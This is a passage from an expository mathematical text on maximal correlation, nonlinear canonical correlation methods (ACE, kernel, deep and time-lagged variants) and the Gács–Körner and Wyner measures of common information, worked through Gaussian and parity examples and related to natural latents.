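In the two-bit parity example, each block has four equally likely values. List them as (+1, +1), (−1, −1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1), so that the first two have product +1 and the last two have product −1. The products in X and Y always agree, which leaves eight possible combinations with probability 1/8 each. Dividing by $\sqrt{1/4 \cdot 1/4}$ gives

$$K = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

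The singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first pair of singular vectors is constant, and we can take the second to be (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 on both sides. Dividing by $\sqrt{P(x)} = 1/2$ gives the feature (1, 1, −1, −1), which is $x_1x_2$. Its correlation with $y_1y_2$ is 1, although each $x_i$ has zero covariance with each $y_j$.

An example from Huang and colleagues gives the same matrix after relabelling. X and Y are random whole numbers from 0 to $2^n-1$ that are always both even or both odd but are otherwise unrelated. Their ordinary correlation is $3/(4^n-1)$, which is 0.2 for n = 2 and 0.00005 for n = 8. Distinguishing the latter from zero would take about two billion samples. The maximal correlation is 1 for every n, because the function that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones always has the same value for X and Y.

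The maximal correlation can be 1 even when the blocks share little. Here they share one bit out of eight. Huang and colleagues recommend also looking at the sum of the singular values, which for n = 8 is 1 out of a possible 255.

### When linear analysis is enough

For two jointly Gaussian variables, the maximal correlation is |ρ|, so no transformation improves on the variables themselves. Papadatos and Xifara (2012), in *A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations*, credit this result to Gebelein and Lancaster and give a short proof. If both variables have mean zero and variance one, then $X = \rho Y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where Z is independent Gaussian noise. It follows that

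$$E[X^2-1 \mid Y] = \rho^2(Y^2-1), \qquad E[X^3-3X \mid Y] = \rho^3(Y^3-3Y)$$

These expressions are Hermite polynomials, a family with one member of each degree, all uncorrelated with one another. The polynomial of degree n in X has correlation $\rho^n$ with its counterpart in Y and none with the others. Any function with finite variance is a sum of Hermite polynomials. If f and g have variance one and weights $\alpha_n$ and $\beta_n$ on them, then

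$$\mathrm{Corr}(f(X),g(Y)) = \sum_{n\ge1} \rho^n\alpha_n\beta_n \;\le\; |\rho|$$

If |ρ| is strictly between 0 and 1, only linear functions reach the limit.

For Gaussian blocks, the features are products of Hermite polynomials in the canonical variates, and the correlation for each product is the product of its factors' correlations. Multiplying correlations can't increase them, so the maximal correlation is the first canonical correlation.

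Using a nonlinear method on such blocks can make shared dimensions harder to count. In the earlier example with canonical correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the largest nonlinear singular values are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.5. The first six belong to functions of the first canonical variate. The second variate appears seventh and the third fiftieth. Similarly, two blocks that share 50 independent fair bits have $2^{50}-1$ uncorrelated features with correlation 1, one for each product of those bits. The number of nonlinear singular values above a cut-off is therefore not an effective rank in the earlier sense.

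Linear functions also give the highest correlation for some variables that are not Gaussian. Papadatos and Xifara cite a result of Dembo and colleagues that this is true of overlapping sums of independent draws from one distribution. For example, if 15 dice are rolled, the total of the first ten and the total of the last ten have a correlation of 0.5, and no functions of the two totals have a higher one.

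### Functions that always agree

Suppose Alice sees X, Bob sees Y, and each must announce a number without communicating. They can always agree by announcing a constant. Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that for blocks with finitely many values, they can do so with a number that varies if and only if the maximal correlation is 1. If f and g are the best pair of functions,

$$E\big[(f(X)-g(Y))^2\big] = 2 - 2R$$

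This is zero exactly when R is 1. Conversely, any varying number on which they always agree has correlation 1 with itself.

Seeing many independent pairs does not increase R. The singular values for the whole collection are products of those for the separate pairs, so the second largest, which is R, is the same as for one pair. If Alice and Bob must each output a fair ±1 bit, they agree with probability at most (1 + R)/2. In O'Donnell's problem with 5% of bits flipped, R is 0.81, so the limit is 90.5%, which they reach by each reporting their own copy of the same bit.

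When X and Y can take infinitely many values, R can equal 1 even though no pair of functions has correlation 1. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024) gives the example of X = M − N and Y = M − 2N, where M and N are independent Poisson counts with mean 1. If X equals a large number m, then Y probably equals m too, and this becomes more likely as m grows but never certain.

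An exact natural latent requires functions that always agree, so dependent finite blocks with R below 1 cannot have one. But R = 1 is not enough, because finite blocks have an exact natural latent if and only if every singular value is 0 or 1. In another example from Huang and colleagues, two devices are both off half the time and both on the other half. When on, each is at one of two levels, and the levels match two times in three. Apart from the singular value for constant functions, the singular values are 1, for whether the devices are on, and 1/3, for the level. Knowing that the devices are on does not make their levels independent, so on-or-off is not a natural latent.

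Maximal correlation also limits how strongly distant parts of a system can be correlated. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* proves that if Y separates X from Z, then $R(X;Z) \le R(X;Y)\,R(Y;Z)$. If each layer of a chain has a maximal correlation of at most 0.9 with the next, no function of the first layer has a correlation above 0.1 with any function of a layer 22 steps away. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, this bound applies at finite distances, but it is not useful when each layer determines the next exactly, as in the logistic map, because every factor is then 1.

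### Alternating conditional expectations

Breiman and Friedman's algorithm of 1985, called alternating conditional expectations, finds the best pair of functions without forming K:

1. Choose a starting function f of X with mean zero.
2. For each y, set g(y) to the average of f(X) given Y = y, and rescale g to variance one.
3. For each x, set f(x) to the average of g(Y) given X = x, and rescale f to variance one.
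4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the functions stop changing.

Each update finds the function most correlated with the one held fixed, so the correlation never falls. The error shrinks by a factor of about (σ₂/σ₁)² per round. In the parity example, if f starts as $x_1 + 0.1\,x_1x_2$, the first update gives $g = y_1y_2$, because given Y, the average of $x_1$ is zero and the average of $x_1x_2$ is $y_1y_2$. If f started as $x_1$ alone, its average would be zero for every y and the algorithm could not continue.

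The algorithm requires conditional averages. When the distribution is unknown, one estimates them by averaging over nearby samples, which become rare as the number of variables grows. The original version therefore uses a sum of single-variable functions, $\sum_i \phi_i(x_i)$. This sum can detect a shared magnitude or variance, but not a parity or a relative sign.

Kinjo and Ohkubo avoid this restriction for known distributions by using tensor trains, which represent a huge table as a product of small matrices, one for each variable. They look for f and g in the same form and improve one small matrix at a time. The computing time per round grows linearly with the number of variables, and every intermediate answer is a lower bound on R.

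One of their tests has ten angles with 32 possible values each, about $10^{15}$ combinations in all. X contains the first eight angles and Y the last two, and the distribution makes

$$\sin x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2^2 + x_3 \;\approx\; x_9 + x_{10}$$

up to noise and full turns of the circle. A laptop took eight seconds to find a correlation of 0.726149, which matches the exact answer, and the function it found ignores the five irrelevant angles. Canonical correlation analysis of the angles would find nothing. All values of $x_{10}$ are equally likely, so $x_9$ alone is independent of X, and so is $x_{10}$ alone. Every covariance between the blocks is therefore zero, although they share about 0.9 bits.

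In another test, 32 magnetic spins formed two groups, and each spin tended to point opposite to those in the other group. The best function of a group depended only on its total magnetisation. The function was nearly linear at high temperature and close to the sign of the magnetisation at low temperature. The algorithm found the relevant quantity without having it specified in advance, as a test of abstractability requires.

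The approach requires a distribution that small matrices can represent, and it may stop at a local maximum. Kinjo and Ohkubo note that further work is needed for distributions in which most configurations are impossible, which an exact conservation law can create.

### Kernel methods

A kernel is a measure of similarity between two values of a block. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where h is its width. Kernel canonical correlation analysis considers functions that compare a new value with each of the N sampled ones:

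$$f(x) = \sum_{n=1}^N \alpha_n\, k(x_n, x)$$

It chooses the weights $\alpha_n$ for X, and similar weights for Y, to maximise the correlation in the sample. Such a function can combine all the variables in a block, so the method can in principle detect a parity.

Without a further constraint, the method gives perfect correlation on any data. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, explain this by counting dimensions. If the N sampled values of a block are distinct, functions built from the Gaussian kernel can take any N values on them. After subtracting the mean, the functions of X and the functions of Y each span all N − 1 dimensions. Each function of X is therefore perfectly correlated with some function of Y, and every sample canonical correlation is 1. The linear method has the same problem when the variables outnumber the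 samples, but adding samples does not fix it here.

The standard remedy adds λ times a measure of each function's roughness to its variance in the denominator of the correlation. The result then depends heavily on λ and the kernel width. As the width approaches zero, the penalised correlation approaches 1/(1 + λ) regardless of the data, which is 0.99 for λ = 0.01. As the width grows with λ fixed, the method approaches linear partial least squares. Karakasis and Saad conclude that a reported correlation is informative only when compared with the value that unrelated data give at the same settings. They also cite a proof by Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton that, under suitable conditions, the estimated functions converge to the best ones as the sample size $N$ grows if λ shrinks more slowly than $N^{-1/3}$.

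The penalty also makes long parities, which are products of many bits, hard to find. For blocks of ±1 bits, the Gaussian kernel is a weighted sum of products of bits, in which a product of k bits has a weight proportional to $\tanh(1/h^2)^k$. The penalty on each product is inversely proportional to its weight, so with ten bits and h² = 10, the penalty on the product of all ten is about a billion times the penalty on a single bit. A much smaller width removes this difference, but then the kernel is close to zero for any two different strings, and nothing can be learned from the sample about new strings.

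### Neural networks

Deep canonical correlation analysis, which Andrew and colleagues introduced in 2013, replaces the kernels with two neural networks, one for X and one for Y. Training adjusts both networks to increase the sum of the canonical correlations between their outputs. Unlike the kernel method, the trained networks can process new data without comparing it with every training sample. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) is a recent application.

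Karakasis and Saad show that sufficiently flexible networks can also produce perfectly matching outputs on a finite sample of unrelated data, by memorising an output for each training example. The usual ridge term does not prevent this, because it stabilises the covariances of the outputs without limiting the functions the networks can learn. Some versions require each output to contain enough information to reconstruct its input. This requirement stops the networks from giving many examples the same output, but it still allows arbitrary distinct outputs and can bring in information that only one block contains. As in the linear case, measuring correlations on held-out data is a direct check for overfitting.

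Spectral losses train networks to approximate K without whitening their outputs. Let f and g now be networks with several outputs, and let Y′ be a value of Y drawn independently of X. One such loss is

$$L = -2\,E\big[f(X)\cdot g(Y)\big] + E\big[(f(X)\cdot g(Y'))^2\big]$$

L equals the squared error of a low-rank approximation to K, apart from a constant. Minimising L therefore recovers the space spanned by the leading features if the networks are flexible enough. Contrastive losses instead train a network to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. The ideal network's output depends on the ratio P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y)), which contains the same information about dependence as K.

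*PEIRA* (2026) uses nonlinear canonical correlation to define the representations that its networks should learn from two views of the same data. It assumes that the dependence between the views is not deterministic. If two blocks contain exactly the same continuous quantity, such as the energy of an isolated gas, infinitely many functions of that quantity have correlation 1, so they cannot be ranked by correlation. A little measurement noise makes it possible to rank them again.

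### Time-lagged methods

Researchers in molecular dynamics, who simulate the motion of atoms in molecules such as proteins, often want to find the slowest changes in a molecule's shape. Wu and Noé's variational approach for Markov processes (VAMP) takes X to be the state at one time and Y the state a fixed lag τ later. It has four steps:

1. Choose a list of functions of the state, such as distances between atoms, or let a neural network learn them.
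2. Compute the covariances among these functions at the same time and at lag τ.
3. Whiten both sides and take the SVD, as in ordinary canonical correlation analysis.
4. Score the list by the sum of the squared singular values on simulations left out of the fit, and keep the list with the highest score.

The method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. In a system at equilibrium whose motion looks the same forwards and backwards in time, a singular value σ at lag τ corresponds to a process with a decay time of −τ/ln σ. For example, a singular value of 0.9 at a lag of 10 nanoseconds gives a decay time of about 95 nanoseconds.

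The result depends greatly on the choice of functions. Successive values of the logistic map are uncorrelated, but adding the square of the current value to the list of functions raises the canonical correlation from 0 to 1. Predicting ten steps ahead this way takes a polynomial of degree 1,024, since every polynomial of lower degree has zero correlation with the value ten steps later.

### The cost of searching for unknown features

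One can also add products of variables to each block and then apply the linear method. A block of 100 variables has 4,950 products of two, about 75 million products of five and 17 trillion products of ten. Linear canonical correlation analysis needed about 400 samples per variable to keep spurious correlations from sampling noise below 0.1. At that rate, adding only the products of two would require roughly two million samples.

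Physical locality can reduce this number. If the 100 variables form a 10 × 10 grid and only neighbours interact, the only products needed are the 180 between neighbours. Adding these and the 100 squares to the original variables gives 380 features, which are enough to express the elastic energy of a patch held together by springs. This would be a practical way to extend Wentworth's test to quantities like energy.

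Long parities remain difficult for a more fundamental reason. Suppose Y is the product of an unknown subset of 100 fair ±1 bits in X. In Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, a method learns only from averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance. Products of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of any one function with all of them sum to at most its mean square. If the function stays between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.001, its average can reveal a dependence for at most a million subsets. There are about $10^{30}$ subsets, so a search could need around $10^{24}$ averages. This argument requires no unproved assumption about computation.

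The limit applies to gradient descent with large batches, because each gradient is then an average with some sampling error, but it does not apply to every algorithm. If the bits are written as 0s and 1s instead of ±1, each sample gives a linear equation modulo 2, and solving the equations identifies the subset from slightly more than 100 noiseless samples. This method fails if even a few values of Y are wrong. Short parities are much easier to find, because one can test every product of two or three bits, and networks trained by gradient descent can also learn them.

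## Correlated information and common information

Two blocks can have a canonical correlation of 0.9 without containing any quantity in common. For example, two thermometers in the same room, each with its own Gaussian error, give strongly correlated readings, but no function of one reading is certain to equal a function of the other unless both functions are constant. Information theorists therefore distinguish mutual information from two kinds of common information. The first is the information that can be computed exactly from either block alone, and the second is the information needed to explain why the blocks are correlated.

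### Two definitions of common information

Mutual information is a number of bits, but there may be no variable that consists of exactly those bits. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) gives the example of two sets of pictures, one of aeroplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. Intuitively, the two sets have the sky in common, so a measure of common information should count the bits needed to describe the sky. Gács and Körner proposed one such measure in 1973, and Wyner another in 1975.

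Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the most detailed variable that each side can compute with certainty:

$$C_{GK}(X;Y) = \max H(W) \quad\text{subject to}\quad W = f(X) = g(Y)$$

Karakasis and Saad give the example of two traffic cameras with different sets of labels. One camera labels a vehicle "car" where the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV". Either label is enough to determine that it is a light vehicle, but only the second camera's label shows which kind.

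If the blocks have finitely many values, one can find this variable by drawing a line between each value x of one block and each value y of the other that can occur together. The lines sort the values into connected groups, and which group the values belong to is the most that both sides can always agree on. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) explains that the common information is zero if there is only one group.

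A little noise can merge the groups. A fair coin flip and a perfect copy of it have one bit of Gács–Körner common information. Replacing 1% of the copies with fresh coin flips makes every combination of flip and copy possible, so the common information drops to zero, while the mutual information only falls to 0.955 bits. This example comes from the 2026 post *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, which connects these measures to natural latents.

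Wyner common information is the size of the simplest variable that accounts for all the dependence:

$$C_W(X;Y) = \min I(X,Y;W) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;Y\mid W) = 0$$

For the earlier coin flip whose record is wrong a tenth of the time, the best W is a hidden fair bit. The flip and the record are both copies of it, each with an independent 5.3% chance of error. This W carries 0.87 bits about the pair, although the flip and the record share only 0.53 bits and have no Gács–Körner common information.

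The three measures always come in the same order:

$$C_{GK}(X;Y) \;\le\; I(X;Y) \;\le\; C_W(X;Y)$$

If X and Y each determine W, then I(X;Y) is at least the entropy of W, which gives the left-hand inequality. If X and Y are independent given W, everything X reveals about Y must come through W, so W carries at least I(X;Y) bits. All three measures are equal exactly when some variable satisfies both conditions, and such a variable is an exact natural latent. In the two-bit parity example, the shared parity is an exact natural latent, and all three measures equal one bit.

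A communication problem shows why explaining a correlation takes more bits than the blocks share. Karakasis and Saad describe a network studied by Gray and Wyner, in which a sender has a common link to two receivers and a private link to each. Suppose one receiver needs a long list of coin flips and the other needs the faulty record of them. Describing both lists takes 1,469 bits per thousand flips. To stay within that total, the sender must put at least 873 bits on the common link, which leaves 298 for each private link. Each receiver then gets 1,171 bits to reconstruct a 1,000-bit list, and the extra 171 bits are about the other receiver's list. If neither receiver may get more than 1,000 bits, the common link has to stay empty and the total rises to 2,000.

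### A correlation of 0.9

For two jointly Gaussian variables with a positive correlation ρ below 1, the Gács–Körner common information is zero, because functions that always agree require a maximal correlation of 1. The best W for Wyner's measure is a standard Gaussian variable that reaches each side with separate noise:

$$X = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,N_x, \qquad Y = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,N_y$$

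It carries $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$ bits. At a correlation of 0.9, the results are:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1.20 |
| Wyner common information | 2.12 |

A high canonical correlation is not evidence that both blocks contain the same quantity. If each block's variable is reduced to one bit that records whether it is above average, the two bits agree 86% of the time at a correlation of 0.9 and 98.6% at 0.999. Yu and Tan study such rates of agreement because Gács–Körner common information is zero for most realistic distributions. *Generalized Common Informations* (2016) notes that Wyner's measure, by contrast, is positive whenever the maximal correlation is positive.

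A Gács–Körner common information of zero can also be misleadingly strict. In the earlier shared-variance example, with 100 entries per block, each side can guess the variance almost without error, but the Gács–Körner common information is exactly zero because every combination of values is possible. Wyner common information and mutual information are both almost exactly one bit, so for practical purposes the two sides have the same quantity.

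For Gaussian blocks with several canonical correlations, Wyner's measure is summed over the pairs of canonical variates. Blocks with the same mutual information can have different totals. One correlation of 0.9 gives the same mutual information as 165 correlations of 0.1, but explaining the single correlation takes 2.1 bits, while explaining the 165 takes 24.

### The part missing from each side

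*two classical answers to what do two variables share* begins a series on Gaussian natural latents. In the comments, its author describes Alice and Bob watching an elephant through cameras on opposite sides of a room. Their pictures are correlated because of what is in the room, but a full explanation of the correlation includes details that neither camera shows.

The missing part can be measured exactly. For someone who knows only X, it is $I(W;Y\mid X)$, the number of bits that Y would add about W. The chain rule says that the information in two variables is the information in one plus whatever the other adds. Applied to what X and Y reveal about W, it gives

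$$I(X,Y;W) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W\mid Y)$$

Applied in both orders to what X and W reveal about Y, it gives

$$I(X;Y) + I(W;Y\mid X) = I(W;Y) + I(X;Y\mid W)$$

Combining the two equations to eliminate $I(W;Y)$ leaves

$$I(W;Y\mid X) + I(W;X\mid Y) = I(X,Y;W) - I(X;Y) + I(X;Y\mid W)$$

This holds for any distribution. If W explains all the dependence, the last term is zero and the two missing parts add up to at least $C_W(X;Y) - I(X;Y)$. For a Gaussian pair this difference is $\log_2(1+\rho)$. The W in the formulas above treats both sides alike, so each side lacks

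$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$$

bits. No other complete explanation can reduce the larger of the two missing parts below this. The missing part rises towards half a bit as the views converge:

| Correlation | Bits in W | Bits missing from each side | Share of W missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 22% |
| 0.999 | 5.48 | 0.50 | 9% |

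The thermometer example explains the half bit. Suppose W is the room's temperature and the first reading is accurate. A second reading with an independent error nearly halves the remaining variance, and halving a variance gives half a bit of information about W, however small the variance already was. When the correlation is exactly 1, the second reading adds nothing, so the missing part suddenly drops to zero.

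Despite the half bit, nearly identical views give similar estimates of W. The best estimates from the two sides typically differ by 0.42 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9, but by only 0.045 at 0.999. The same argument for the half bit applies to other continuous quantities, such as the unknown bias of a coin that Alice and Bob each flip many times. But noise does not always cause a half-bit loss. If the shared quantity has only a few possible values, as in the shared-variance example, each side can recover almost all of it.

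Karakasis and Saad show that adding views can only lower Gács–Körner common information and can only raise Wyner's. With 100 thermometers whose readings all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, W carries 4.9 bits, and any single reading provides 1.7 of them. Once 99 readings are known, the last adds only 0.007 bits about W. A quantity can therefore be largely missing from each small part of a system and still be recoverable from almost any large collection of parts.

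### Leaving some dependence unexplained

Wentworth and Lorell designed natural latents to tolerate errors, so the next step is to let W leave some of the dependence unexplained. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, found the smallest W for any given allowance. They proved that a Gaussian W is optimal, which is hard to show because averaging two valid choices of W need not give a valid one. If α is the correlation between X and Y that remains once W is known, the unexplained dependence is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\alpha^2)$ bits. Substituting their solution into the chain-rule identity shows that each side then lacks

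$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+\alpha}$$

bits. At a correlation of 0.9, leaving 0.1 of the 1.20 bits unexplained cuts the missing part from 0.46 bits to 0.24. The best compromise makes the unexplained dependence and the missing part equal, at 0.18 bits each. As the views converge, this minimum rises to about 0.21 bits. No natural latent for a Gaussian pair can have smaller errors on all counts.

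### Several canonical correlations

When Gaussian blocks have several canonical correlations, the smallest W brings all the strong ones down to the same remaining correlation α. It leaves out any component whose correlation is already at or below α. For the familiar example with correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the components drop out at these points:

| Bits left unexplained | Components in W | Bits in W | Bits missing from each side |
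|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.06 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 2.63 | 0.62 |
| 0.42 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest component drops out first, and it is also the last to enter the information bottleneck's message. If 0.42 of the 1.41 shared bits are left unexplained, two components drop out, along with about four-fifths of the information that each side lacks.

*Common Information Components Analysis* (Gastpar and Sula, 2020) turns this into an algorithm that finds the smallest W for a chosen allowance and then estimates W from each block separately. For Gaussian blocks, this gives the leading canonical variates, and the allowance determines how many. The algorithm can also recover a hidden bit like the one in the two-bit parity example, but it requires the full joint distribution.

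Based on the Gaussian result, the 2026 series predicts that as observers get farther apart and correlations weaken, a concept they share should lose components one at a time rather than gradually blur. The series suggests looking for this pattern in the representations that neural networks learn.

The mathematics supports only part of this prediction. In the earlier two-channel chain, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 per step and 0.1 bits allowed to go unexplained, the best W has two components for up to two steps, one from three to nine, and none from ten on. The remaining component also weakens, from 0.90 bits at three steps to 0.05 at nine. The information the components carry therefore declines smoothly, even though their number falls in jumps. An experiment that only counted components above a cut-off would reveal the jumps but not the gradual decline.

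The series' author also cautions that the universe is not even approximately jointly Gaussian, and that it is unclear how much one can learn about the general case from these results. The chain-rule identity holds for any distribution, but using it to calculate the missing part requires Wyner's common information, and Sula and Gastpar note that this has an explicit solution for only a handful of distributions.
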